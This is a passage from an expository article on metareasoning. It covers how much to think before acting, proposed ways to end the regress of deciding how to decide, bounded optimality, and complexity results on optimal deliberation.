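She might not need a separate study anyway. If she can monitor the quality of her answer, starting work is the most efficient way in this problem to learn whether to work. Six minutes are enough to tell the two cases apart, and her average is again about 23.9.

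### Whether each level matters less than the one below

We can add a third level to the version in which she can't see her progress. Suppose that looking up τ takes either 3 or 18 minutes, with equal chance. This subtracts 0.5 or 3, an average of 1.75, so she gains 0.25 on average by looking it up. If she knew in advance how long the search would take, she would do it only when it takes 3 minutes, and would gain 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average. Knowing the length of the search is therefore worth 0.5, or 3 minutes. If she can give up a search that isn't finished after 3 minutes, knowing its length is worth half as much.

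Thinking about the problem is worth 21.9, learning τ is worth 2.0, and learning how long it would take to learn τ is worth at most 0.5. If each further level were worth a quarter of the one before, all the levels above the first would together be worth less than 2.7, or about 16 minutes. The fourth level would be worth about 45 seconds, so she should not go that far if it takes her a minute just to consider the question.

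Values fall for a general reason. Suppose a study would improve her decision by v on average, before its cost. However much she learns about the study beforehand, it can't gain her more than v. Without that knowledge, she can skip the study and lose nothing, so advice on whether to do it is worth at most v. In the bet on π, computing the digit is worth at most $9, so finding out whether it is worth computing is also worth at most $9.

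However, this only rules out an increase, and the value may hardly fall. Suppose that looking up τ is normally instant, but one time in a hundred it crashes the computer and loses her 198. Looking it up is worth 2.0 before subtracting the expected loss of 1.98, so it gains her 0.02 on average and she should do it, but only just. Knowing in advance whether the computer will crash is worth 1.96, almost as much as knowing τ. Higher levels can therefore matter a great deal when a little thinking carries a small risk of a large loss.

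The limit of v also applies only to advice about one study for one decision. If she faces a hundred problems of the same kind, learning once how to tell their values of τ is worth about 200, or 20 hours of her time. She might also discover a new method. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a book of algorithms contains a method with a τ of 0.2, with which she would think for 47 minutes and net 90.2. The book is then worth about 6.8, before subtracting the time it takes to read. That is more than three times the value of knowing whether her present method has a τ of 2 or 10. In Lipman's scheme, reading the book belongs to a higher level than trying a method she already knows. Its value isn't limited by the value of the methods she knows, because the book can add to her options as well as help her choose among them.

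These figures all depend on her initial beliefs. In the earlier example, an agent who wrongly believed that τ was 10 never started work. If she is certain that τ is 10, she also expects to gain nothing by finding out τ, or by considering whether to find it out, so every level looks worthless to her. The values shrink to nothing as fast as possible, but only because she judges each level by the same mistaken belief that a higher level was supposed to check.

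## Proposed ways to end the regress

Everyone who acts has stopped deciding how to decide, usually after one level or none. The saver might get out her calculator and, if asked why she hadn't thought longer about how to use the hour, say that she had to start somewhere. Some writers defend roughly that answer. Others argue that she can be right to start without an answer, or that someone else should have worked it out for her.

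### Stopping without a further reason

The best argument for Johansen's appeal to intuition is that a person can consider only a limited number of reasons before she acts, so the last one rests on something she hasn't reasoned about. But this is true wherever she stops, so someone who acts on her first impulse could use the same argument as someone who stops after ten levels.

Intuitions about when to stop can still be good, as they often were among the chess players and in the click experiments. But those people had plenty of practice and quick feedback. The saver has neither, so her feeling that she has thought enough is less reliable.

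In 1983 Jon Elster proposed a more definite rule. At some level the agent should stop deliberating and act, and she should make that decision by satisficing. She then only has to show that what she has is good enough, not that more thought would be wasted. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the appeal of this with a shelf of artisanal vinegars. A shopper who insists on the best bottle may be there for half an hour, while one who will accept any affordable bottle with the right flavor can leave almost at once.

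Thorstad doubts that satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, helps with the regress. If "good enough" is the standard for judging what an agent does, she might not meet it by acting without further thought. If satisficing is her method of searching, she has to set the standard, choose which options to look at first, and decide when to raise or lower the standard. People often deliberate about all of these choices, and each deliberation raises the question of how to conduct it.

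The choice of standard can matter a good deal. Suppose that there are plenty of hotel rooms, that their values to a guest are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each room she looks at subtracts 2 from her total. With a standard of 80, she looks at five rooms on average and books one worth 90 on average, for a net of 80. No other standard does better on average, and 80 is Weitzman's reservation price for a long row of identical boxes. With a standard of 95, she nets only 57.5 on average because she looks at about 20 rooms. A standard of 20 gives the same average net because she takes almost any room.

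Elster could reply, using the same numbers, that a rough guess does nearly as well as a calculation, because any standard between 60 and 90 nets her at least 75. But to guess roughly right, she must already know something about the rooms. If she is used to much better hotels and sets her standard at 99, she will look at a hundred rooms on average and lose about 100.

Treating "good enough" as a standard of rationality raises another difficulty. Michael Slote, who defended such a standard in 1984, imagined a woman who sells her home for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she can rationally turn down free money, since she could at least give it to charity. Someone is in much the same position if she stops thinking because her plan is good enough, even though she can see that one more second of thought would improve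 it.

Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, gives up on finding a best place to stop. He calls the question of when one has thought enough "Hamlet's problem". He treats each analysis of a decision as a defeasible argument, meaning that a fuller analysis can overturn it.

His example is whether to rent an Alfa Romeo at San Francisco airport. He puts the chance that his department will pay at 0.4. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving the car, he values renting it at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, which gives an expected value of 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so he has an argument for the Alfa. Then he remembers that his department chairman will be annoyed. This lowers the two values to 8 and −4 and the expected value to 0.8, so he now has a better argument for the economy car. He could also consider whether it will rain and what his friends will think.

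Loui accepts that spelling out such considerations can change the choice, whereas in Savage's idealised theory it couldn't, because the first analysis would already have reflected them all. He also questions whether "optimal" means anything for an analysis that one can always extend. An agent may reason about whether to extend it, and sometimes should, but doesn't have to, because "at some level, one has to take one's chances."

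To show how natural this is, Loui imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport. Raiffa asks for every relevant distinction, effect and possible action. Loui says there isn't time, so Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones. If Loui asks how important they must be, Raiffa could suggest modelling what would be lost by leaving things out, or starting with whatever comes to mind and refining the analysis later. Loui thinks that traditional decision theorists accept only the first suggestion, and that the second is the sensible one.

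The second suggestion doesn't include a way to stop deliberating. Loui assumes that time runs out and the agent then does what looks best. He admits that an argument for acting now would reopen Hamlet's problem, because the agent would have to decide whether to look for a counter-argument. His approach therefore suits a traveller at the front of the queue better than the saver, who could keep refining her analysis for weeks. He also says that good strategies for controlling thought should be separated from bad ones in advance, which leaves part of the problem to whoever does that.

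### Stopping when more thought is not clearly better

It isn't obvious what the regress problem is, or whether there is one. Smith (1991) subtitled her paper *Deciding How to Decide* "Is There a Regress Problem?" In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin treats the problem as one about justification and starts with questions that come up before any choice, such as whether one has thought of enough alternatives. He answers that deliberation must end after finitely many steps, and that the agent is justified in ending it once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than one of the actions open to her.

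In the earlier example where τ was equally likely to be 2 or 10, learning its value was worth 12 minutes of the agent's time. If she has no idea whether finding out would take five minutes or thirty, it isn't obviously better than starting work, so she may start without showing that starting is best. Unlike Elster's agent, who needs a standard for what is good enough, Lin's only has to compare things she could do now.

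Whether Lin's condition is met depends largely on what is obvious to the agent. The agent who was wrongly certain that τ was 10 saw nothing to gain from thinking, so by Lin's condition she was justified in not starting, although she missed a net gain of 47.8. A defender can reply that the condition concerns whether it was reasonable to stop given how things looked to her, and that people can make reasonable mistakes.

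If an agent has to think to find out whether something is obvious, she must first decide whether to do that thinking, and the regress continues. So the condition has to concern what she can see without effort, much as Lipman assumed that picking the best-looking option takes no effort.

Lin compares the problem with an older one about beliefs. If every belief needs another belief to support it, the chain of support seems to have no end. Some philosophers accept endless chains, but they don't think anyone goes through every link. They think a belief can have support that its owner never puts into words. Similarly, a person might have a good reason to stop deliberating without ever stating it to herself.

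Tarsney (2019) tries to end a related regress about norms, in which someone is unsure which moral theory is right, then unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on. He argues that the regress can end if at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it. He chooses the enkratic principle, which is roughly that one should do what one believes one ought to do.

A sceptic will ask why this principle should be exempt from doubt when others aren't. Tarsney replies that it is independently plausible, and that exempting it is more modest than exempting a moral theory. But the principle doesn't help the saver much, because she hasn't yet formed a belief about how long she ought to think.

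### Judging from outside

Many have concluded from the regress that anyone who takes seriously the resources that thinking uses must give up on optimising. Icard replies that his formula, V(π) = U(π) − C(π), is used to assess a way of thinking from outside, so the agent needn't even try to score well on it.

In the earlier example, the saver scored $1,250 by spending an hour, which she valued at $50, with the calculator. She gets that score if she uses the calculator out of habit. If she first spends three hours checking that the calculator is worth an hour, she makes the same final decision but scores $1,100. An observer doesn't need another formula for those three hours, because they already count towards C. All of a person's levels of thinking are part of one program with one score, so the assessment doesn't create a regress.

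However, this assesses the saver without guiding her. Knowing that the best way of thinking is the one with the highest score doesn't help her decide whether to get out the calculator.

Icard replies that people can use such assessments to choose which "habits of mind" to cultivate. He quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared operations of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments. A teacher could train students to use a calculator for any choice involving more than $1,000, and years later they would do it without deliberating. Icard concedes that such knowledge may be of limited use to someone in the middle of a decision, and that some good qualities are hard to acquire by aiming at them.

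He also distinguishes not trying to maximise from choosing an option that is plainly worse than another. An outside assessor can therefore approve of a saver who relies on a good habit instead of trying to maximise, without approving of Slote's home-seller, who chooses a plainly worse option.

### Moving the choice to a designer

People acquire many of their habits without anyone planning them, but a designer can plan a computer program's habits. Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the idea of optimality should apply to the designer's choice.

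A chess program that is certain to find the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A better program would find the best sequence of computations for each move, which is one interpretation of Good's type II rationality. But finding this sequence also takes computation, often more than finding the move. And if we consider only a single decision, it is hard to see how the program could justify settling for less than the best sequence.

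They therefore judge the whole program over all the situations it may meet. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run would do better there on average. They compare this to the shift in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies. Any metareasoning the program does is part of the program, so the machine's limits apply to it too.

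Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is a standard that some real program can always meet. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't identify one that does.

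One proposal considers a simple machine that sorts letters by handwritten zip code. The machine runs one or more recognisers, which are programs for reading the code, and then sends the letter to a bin. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has sorted the current one. The designer knows how long each recogniser takes and how good its answers are, and she chooses a fixed sequence of recognisers for the machine to run. When the machine has to act, it uses the answer of the best recogniser that has finished.

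Suppose that the fast recogniser takes 2 seconds and gives answers worth 0.3 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds for answers worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for answers worth 0.7. The best program then depends on the kind of time pressure:

| When the machine has to act | Best program | Average value per letter |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 6 seconds | Medium only | 0.50 |
| After exactly 8 seconds | Slow only | 0.70 |
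| No deadline, but each second subtracts 0.05 | Slow only | 0.35 |
| No deadline, but each second subtracts 0.09 | Fast only | 0.12 |
| At any moment in the first 10 seconds, with equal chance | Fast, then medium | 0.30 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that a single recogniser is enough whenever the deadline is known or each second of delay lowers an answer's value by a fixed amount, because running a weaker recogniser first would only use up time. With a known deadline, the right choice is the best recogniser that finishes in time. With a fixed loss per second, it is the recogniser whose answers are worth most after subtracting the loss over its running time.

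A quick first answer can be useful when the deadline is uncertain. Running the fast recogniser first gives the machine something to act on if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which happens half the time and adds 0.15. It also delays the medium recogniser by two seconds, which subtracts 0.10. In the paper's own example, the fast recogniser's answers are worth only 0.2, so the gain is 0.10 and the two effects cancel. The sequence is then worth 0.25, the same as the medium recogniser alone. This assumes that the machine gets enough warning to act on the answer it has.

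The designer sets in advance how long the machine spends on every letter, so the machine never has to work this out. But the designer is limited too, and can choose wrongly. If she installs the slow recogniser because letters arrive every 8 seconds, and the interval then shrinks to 6, the machine will never finish in time. It will earn nothing, whereas the medium recogniser would have earned 0.5 per letter.

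Das raises a similar objection to bounded optimality in general. The best program depends on which problems the agent should expect, and it isn't obvious how to determine which those are. He adds that finding the best program is typically intractable even for a designer who knows what to expect. She must therefore decide how long to look for a good program, which starts the regress again.

A defender can point out that she works before the first letter arrives and, like the designers of language models, spreads her effort over many cases. If a better sequence adds 0.05 per letter, it adds 500,000 over ten million letters, which justifies thinking about it for a long time. She still doesn't know exactly how long to think, but a moderate error matters less to her than to an agent with one decision to make.

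Russell and Subramanian also offer a way to rely less on forecasts. They define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalises the way computer scientists compare algorithms on large problems. They construct programs that have this property under any time pressure, so the designer doesn't need to know the deadline in advance, though she still needs to know what kind of problem the program will face.

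The saver can act as her own designer to some extent. She could decide once to raise her contribution by a fixed percentage each year, set up the payment, and spare herself the annual hour. She would then rely on a forecast of her circumstances over the next thirty years.

### Judging each level separately

Following Simon, many theorists of bounded rationality hold that an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating. They would say that even a foolish action was rational if the person stopped thinking at the right point. For example, if satisficing was a sensible way to look for a hotel room, then booking a barely adequate room was rational too. Thorstad calls this approach "the way of indirection".

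Some theorists extend it to the regress. They identify the best option in a complete list like Lipman's, or an action that the rational choice at every sufficiently high level would lead to, and count whatever follows from it as rational. Thorstad objects that this forces them to give the same verdict on an action, the deliberation behind it and the metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking) behind that, although he thinks these often deserve different verdicts.

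His main example is the bat-and-ball puzzle, with its tempting wrong answer of ten cents. Suppose someone answers 100 questions like this and her quick answer is wrong on four of them. Each error loses her 10 points, and checking an answer by doing the sum takes effort worth 1 point. She loses 40 points if she never checks and 100 if she always does. Now suppose she feels uneasy about ten of the questions, including three of the four she got wrong. If she checks only those ten, she loses 20 points, 10 for the effort and 10 for the remaining error.

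That policy is sensible, but it may fail on the bat-and-ball question. If it does, Thorstad would say that she monitored and controlled her thinking rationally but deliberated badly and reached an irrational answer. A theorist who accepts indirection has to say that nothing irrational happened at any level.

Thorstad proposes to judge each level directly. Booking a room is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing a room does. The effort of searching counts in the second comparison but not in the first, so the guest can search rationally and still make an irrational booking. Thorstad applies the standard of doing what is best at every level, which is why he can criticise the home-seller.

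As evidence for the separation, he notes that people usually take back their answer when someone points out the mistake. They may say they had good reasons for answering quickly, but they don't insist the ball costs ten cents. This is fairly weak evidence, because people also take back beliefs that were reasonable when they formed them. Someone who trusted a good weather forecast of sunshine will change her mind when it rains, and nobody would call her earlier belief irrational. The bat-and-ball case differs in one respect, because the person already had all the information she needed.

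That difference bears on Savage's bettor, who also has all the information she needs. If the time and effort of thinking play no part in judging actions, her refusal to bet on the correct digit looks irrational, even though she was right not to compute it. Some readers will find this too harsh. Icard sees some force in this objection, because working out what one ought to do can take a lot of time and effort. A critic could reply that "mistaken" describes her refusal better than "irrational".

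Sometimes it matters a good deal whether we judge what people do or how they decide. Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because her job, her children and the bills take up her attention. She can't repay the loan, and the family loses its home. He argues that taking the loan must have been irrational, because her family can blame her for it. Yet she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could. Someone who thinks people should bear the results of their own irrational choices, but not of bad luck, must decide whether to judge the loan or the way she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks we should usually give the way people decide at least as much weight as what they do.

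Thorstad answers the regress by arguing that people face several decision problems, each of which can have a rational solution. How many they face depends on how many levels offer them real options, which on many views is only the first few. At a very high level, the rational solution may be to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much time and effort, and be too unreliable, to be worth starting. People don't need a theory of their own thinking to handle the lower levels. Thorstad cites research suggesting that they control their deliberation largely by attending to feelings that arise as they think, like the unease about the ten questions.

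In Mongin's example, the recommended rule for the firm kept changing as he added levels, and he took this as a sign that optimising can undermine itself. But if each level is a separate problem with its own answer, as Thorstad holds, the same answer doesn't have to hold at every level.

This removes the threat that nothing is rational, but it doesn't let an agent work out the levels one at a time. Comparing methods is more useful to the saver if she will use the chosen method well, and an hour of deliberation is a greater loss if she could have spent it on something better. To judge one level, she needs to know what will happen at the others. Thorstad can leave this to an observer, but then his proposal, like Icard's, can be used to assess the saver's choices but doesn't help her make them.

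### Which question each proposal answers

The proposals compete less than they seem to, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What is it rational to do? | Lin: stop once more thought isn't obviously better. Icard: use whichever way of thinking does best, net of its cost. Thorstad: do what is best at each level. | How she can tell, in time to use the answer |
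| What should a theorist or designer model? | Conlisk: one level of deciding how much to think. Lipman: a complete list of procedures. Russell and Subramanian: the programs that a given machine can run. | Where the agent's beliefs, or the forecast of her problems, come from |
| What should the agent do next? | Johansen: follow intuition. Elster: take what is good enough. Loui: start, refine, and act when time runs out. | Whether the result will be any good |

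Some of the objections arise from using an answer to one question as an answer to another. Someone choosing a vinegar can follow Elster's rule, but the rule doesn't explain why it is rational to stop where she does. Icard's formula explains how a habit can be rational, but someone who needs to act in the next minute can't use it to choose a habit.

The mail sorter is the only case here where one answer serves all three purposes. The best sequence of recognisers is the rational one for the machine to run, the designer can find it by modelling the machine, and to follow it the machine only has to run the next recogniser. This works because the designer knows how long the recognisers take, how good their answers are and how the letters arrive. The saver doesn't have this kind of information about her own thinking, and gathering it would take some of the hour she is trying to divide.

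## Why no general formula is known

A general formula would take a description of any agent, her problems and her methods, and return the best way to divide her time between acting, deliberating, improving her methods and checking them. The designer of the mail sorter had something like this for one machine. The statement that there is no such formula for agents in general could mean that nobody has found one, that none can be computed efficiently, or that none can exist.

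In one sense a formula does exist. Hay and colleagues defined the best policy as the one that maximises the expected payoff minus the cost of all the computations, and a computer with enough time could work out this policy for any finite problem that fits their model. People still lack a formula they could use before the time for deciding has passed. Several results in computer science help to explain why, but they support different claims, and each depends on assumptions that many practical decisions don't meet.

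### Three hard problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Yes-or-no problems of this kind make up the class P. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it.

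Conitzer and Sandholm found where three metareasoning problems stand on this scale:

| What the agent has to decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How to divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems, when she knows exactly how each answer would improve | NP-complete |
| Which option to examine first, when she has too little time to examine them all and will choose one at the end | NP-hard |
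| Which questions to ask, and in what order, to find out what situation she is in | NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to each question; PSPACE-hard in general |

The newspaper company with three cities must decide how to divide its time. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete by showing that anyone who could always solve it quickly could also pack knapsacks quickly, which computer scientists already knew was an NP-complete task. For example, suppose a hiker can carry 7 kilos and wants items worth at least 9 in total. Her three items weigh 3, 4 and 5 kilos and are worth 4, 5 and 7.

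Each item becomes a problem to think about. The item's weight becomes the number of hours before the answer starts to improve, and its value becomes the number of hours the answer then improves, by 1 an hour, before it stops. The agent has 7 + 9 = 16 hours, and the question is whether she can gain 9. She needs nine hours of improvement, which leaves at most seven for the unproductive beginnings, so the problems she works on must correspond to items that fit in the knapsack. In this example, she can succeed only with the first two. The same translation works for every knapsack.

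The example also shows that starting with the item that gains the most per hour doesn't always give the best result. The 5-kilo item has the highest rate, gaining 7 in 12 hours, while the others gain 4 in 7 hours and 5 in 9. An agent who starts with it has only four hours left and ends up with 8.

Choosing what to examine first is hard even if the agent can examine each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, each of which may hold a different metal. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The chance of finding gold is one in eight, and the chances of finding silver and copper are one in two each. The robot has five units of time. A test for silver takes three, and a test for gold or copper takes two. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds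 silver and for copper if it doesn't, because once it has found silver, finding copper wouldn't change its decision. This earns 2.28 on average. The best plan starting with copper earns 2.25, and the best starting with gold earns 2.23. With three sites, a computer can compare all the plans, but their number grows very quickly as sites are added.

Another robot reaches a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase earns 2 and jumping over a hole earns 1, but a mistake would destroy the robot, so it walks away with nothing unless it is certain what the gap is. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other test could identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. That test can never identify the gap alone, but its result determines which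 test the robot should do next, and this plan earns 5/12 on average instead of 1/3. The robot therefore can't build the best plan by always picking the best single test.

These results support the claim that no efficiently computable formula gives the exact optimum in every case. Many individual cases are easy, and dividing time among problems is hard only when the numbers are very large. For example, if the newspaper company divides its five hours into whole minutes, a computer can find the best split between two cities for every total up to 300 minutes, then include the third city, with about 90,000 additions in all.

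The results also assume a fixed limit on thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how hard the problems are if the agent can think for as long as she likes but thinking longer reduces her payoff. The newspaper company would avoid the difficulty if each hour of thinking cost it a fixed amount of money, because it could then decide about each city separately. Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning.

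### Planning while the world moves

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Christopher Lin, Kolobov and colleagues reached a result that looks more hopeful. (This Lin is a computer scientist, not the Lin who wrote about the regress.) They consider agents that alternate between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the rover either follows its current plan or runs its planning program a little longer while the storm gets closer.

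The right choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planning program has got. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues combine the two into one larger decision problem and prove that solving it is at most polynomially harder than running the program to the end. They also prove that the larger problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. The rover decides only when to run its one program, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm's agents must choose among many combinations of things to think about.

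Even so, they call optimal metareasoning of this kind "utterly impractical". Their proof builds the larger problem by running the planning program until it finishes and recording every stage. A grid of 10,000 squares and a program that takes a million steps produce ten billion combined states. By then the rover has a finished plan, so there is no need to work out whether planning is worthwhile. A quicker construction may exist, but it would require predicting how the program would progress. The rover would also have to decide how to divide its time between the larger problem and ordinary planning, which starts the regress.

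The theorem in this work puts an upper limit on how much harder optimal metareasoning can be than optimal reasoning, but it sets no lower limit. Sezener therefore overstates the result when he cites it as a proof that optimal metareasoning is harder. His practical conclusion is still plausible. If an agent already reasons well, perfect metareasoning would probably leave it worse off than no metareasoning, because it would reach the same answer with more computation. A little metareasoning may be better than either.

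### Another problem of the same kind

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object to adding a cost term at all. If an agent finds it too hard to choose the policy with the highest utility U, it might instead maximize U − C, where C is the cost of evaluating the policy. But this is another problem of perfect rationality, and C leaves out the resources needed to solve it. Like Conlisk, they say the new problem is typically harder than the original. They conclude that an agent can never fully account for its own resources for deliberation.

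The argument that a cost is always left out is the regress in another form. Ortega and his co-authors don't prove their generalisation about difficulty, and it has exceptions. When the saver compared copying last year's figure, using a calculator and seeing an adviser, subtracting the three costs was the easiest part. The comparison becomes hard when there are very many ways of thinking, or when the value of one depends on which others she uses. Ortega and his co-authors object only to treating metareasoning as a formal solution to the problem of bounded rationality, not to agents using it.

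In their own solution, the agent tries to maximise U until something interrupts it at a moment it couldn't foresee. To an observer, it seems to have balanced U against some cost C, although it never considered C. In a simple version, the agent draws options at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on how good it is. If one option in a hundred is acceptable, it inspects about a hundred on average, whether there are ten thousand options or a million. It would have to inspect every option to be sure of finding the best one.

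A single number, α, controls how demanding the agent is by setting how much utility it will give up to save a given amount of searching. The agent doesn't have to calculate how much effort each policy takes, so this regress doesn't arise. But someone still has to choose α, just as the designers of language models had to choose a penalty per token.

### What no program can do

The best support for the claim that no general formula can exist is a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. It states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The tester would therefore be wrong about that program.

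Suppose an agent loses 1 point by starting a program, however long it runs, and gains 100 points if the program ever finishes. Starting it is worth 99 points if the program will finish and −1 if it won't. A formula that always gave the correct value of running a computation could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. No general method can do this for every program, so no such formula can exist.

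But the theorem only rules out a formula that is right about every program. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the program will finish, she can value starting it at 49 and decide on that basis. The theorem also applies only when there is no time limit. With a deadline, a general test exists, because anyone can find out whether a program will finish within an hour by running it for an hour. But that is little help to someone deciding whether to spend the hour, and no test that works for all programs is much quicker.

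An agent might instead ask which method of solving a problem she should end up with. Some problems have no best method, so no formula can identify one. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967, shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Where one program takes a million steps, another might take a thousand, and a third would be much faster again.

Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and they do not come up in ordinary work. Each faster program can also be slower on a finite number of inputs, which could include every input that anyone will ever use. As in Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a real computer can hold only a finite number of programs, so one of them must do best.

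In their no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never examine an option twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that there are three options, each good or bad, and an agent has time to examine two. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, she finds a good option three times out of four, whichever option she examines first and whether or not she uses the result to choose the second.

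This average gives equal weight to worlds in which examining one option reveals nothing about the others. Most real problems have more structure. If quality never falls from left to right, only four of the eight arrangements remain. Someone who examines only the rightmost option will find a good one in three of those four, compared with one if she examines only the leftmost. So the theorems rule out a formula that does better than others without assuming anything about the problems it will be used on, but they don't prevent someone from doing better by using what she knows about her problems.

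### Options that nobody has thought of

The value of thinking depends on what thinking would reveal, and the agent often can't list the possibilities. Savage's bettor, who doesn't know the remote digit of π, at least knows that it is one of ten. Igor Douven (2002), in *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation*, considers someone deciding how to spend an evening. She takes the best option she has thought of, but she would have thought of a better one if she had deliberated longer. Standard decision theory takes her list of options as given, so her choice is rational by its standard. Yet whether she chose well seems to depend partly on whether she should have looked for more options.

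Suppose someone values going to a film at 50 and staying at home at 40, and is sure of both figures. Comparing them further would gain her nothing. But she has forgotten that a friend is giving a concert this evening, which she would value at 90, so a few minutes of thought could gain her 40. She can't include the concert in her calculation and give it a probability without first thinking of it, and by then she would no longer need to look for it.

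She could include it without naming it. If ten more minutes of thought have turned up something better on one evening in five, worth 30 more on average, then ten minutes are worth 6 before she subtracts anything for the time they take. Douven himself argues that a recognisably Bayesian theory (one based on probabilities and expected utility) can take such considerations into account.

However, this estimate relies on a record of similar evenings. Someone who faces an unfamiliar problem is more likely to have missed a good option and has less evidence about how often further thought would find one. The saver may never have heard of the type of account that would suit her best. No theorem shows that she couldn't make a reasonable estimate, but her case fits the first claim, that researchers can write down the value of thinking but haven't found a general way to obtain the numbers.

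### Whether minds could have found the best strategies

The hardness results also raise a problem for psychologists who explain human thinking as the best use of limited resources. If finding the best way of thinking is intractable, they need to explain how people came to think that way. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to solve the intractable problem directly, because evolution has already found good ways of making most decisions.

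Rich and her co-authors reply that this only moves the difficulty. In their definition of the task, evolution is given a set of situations, the value of each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds that use different amounts of resources. It must find a mind that reaches a certain level of performance without exceeding a limit on resources. They prove that this task is intractable whether the minds are resource-rational or consist of simple rules of thumb or many specialised modules. The proof works like the one about knapsacks, but starts from a different hard problem.

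Designing a mind is easy if the mind can calculate everything, as standard decision theory assumes. One short program that tries every action and picks the best would work in any environment, so evolution would have little to search for. But that program would take far too long to run. Making a mind easier to design makes it harder for the mind to choose an action, and vice versa.

Rich and colleagues accept that evolution has no goal, but argue that random mutation and selection can't reliably achieve what no efficient program can, even one that uses chance. They apply the same reasoning to cultural evolution, and it would also cover individual learning.

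Some theorists say instead that people only behave as if they were optimising. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) examined five things this could mean and concluded that none of them avoids the problem. If people's behavior matches the solution to an intractable problem, something has to produce that match. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) likewise reject the idea that people use heuristics to compute an intractable function. A fast heuristic will sometimes give a different answer from the function, so a theory that says people compute the function describes them wrongly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend changing the theory's description of what the mind computes.

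A better defence is that approximate or local optima are enough. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people use another heuristic to choose among heuristics, and that this comes close to the best balance of accuracy and effort. Natural selection could produce a mind that no small change would improve, even if a very different mind would be better.

The proof by Rich and colleagues already covers part of this defence, because the required level of performance can be far below the best. Finding a mind that is merely good enough is therefore also intractable, if "good enough" means a level fixed in advance that evolution must reach in every possible environment. But evolution isn't guaranteed to reach such a level everywhere. Many species died out, and the survivors may have lived in environments where a good way of thinking was easy to find. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly"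 in this way, though they point out that this is not yet an explanation. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that in some cases natural selection would need an unrealistic number of generations to reach even a local optimum.

Accepting local optima makes resource rationality less useful for prediction. A psychologist can no longer work out how people think by calculating the best strategy, because people may have settled on a different one. Icard accepts that the objection matters for this use of the theory, and adds that in complex settings the theorist can't find the best program either. The objection matters less for judging people's thinking from outside, because a strategy can score well without being the best. The click experiments used problems small enough for researchers to solve, so they can't show how close people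 come to the optimum when nobody can calculate it.

### Guarantees for simple rules

Someone who will accept slightly less than the best can often avoid the hardness results. Suppose an agent must divide her time among 100 problems, each worth at most 100, and knows how each answer would improve with time. Finding the exact best division may be intractable, but if she rounds every value down to a whole number, a computer can tabulate the least time needed to reach each possible total. This takes around a hundred million simple steps, which is little work for a computer. Rounding loses her less than 1 on each problem, so if the best division would earn 5,000, the one she finds earns at least 4,900, or 98 per cent of that.

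Other rules have a guarantee even though the agent knows almost nothing in advance. Suppose she has a reliable method that takes 10 hours, and a clever one that may finish in minutes or never. She can try the clever method for 10 hours, then switch if it hasn't finished. If it finishes in that time, she has done as well as possible. If it doesn't, she takes 20 hours, when the reliable method alone would have taken 10. So she never takes more than twice as long as someone who knew from the start which method to use. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

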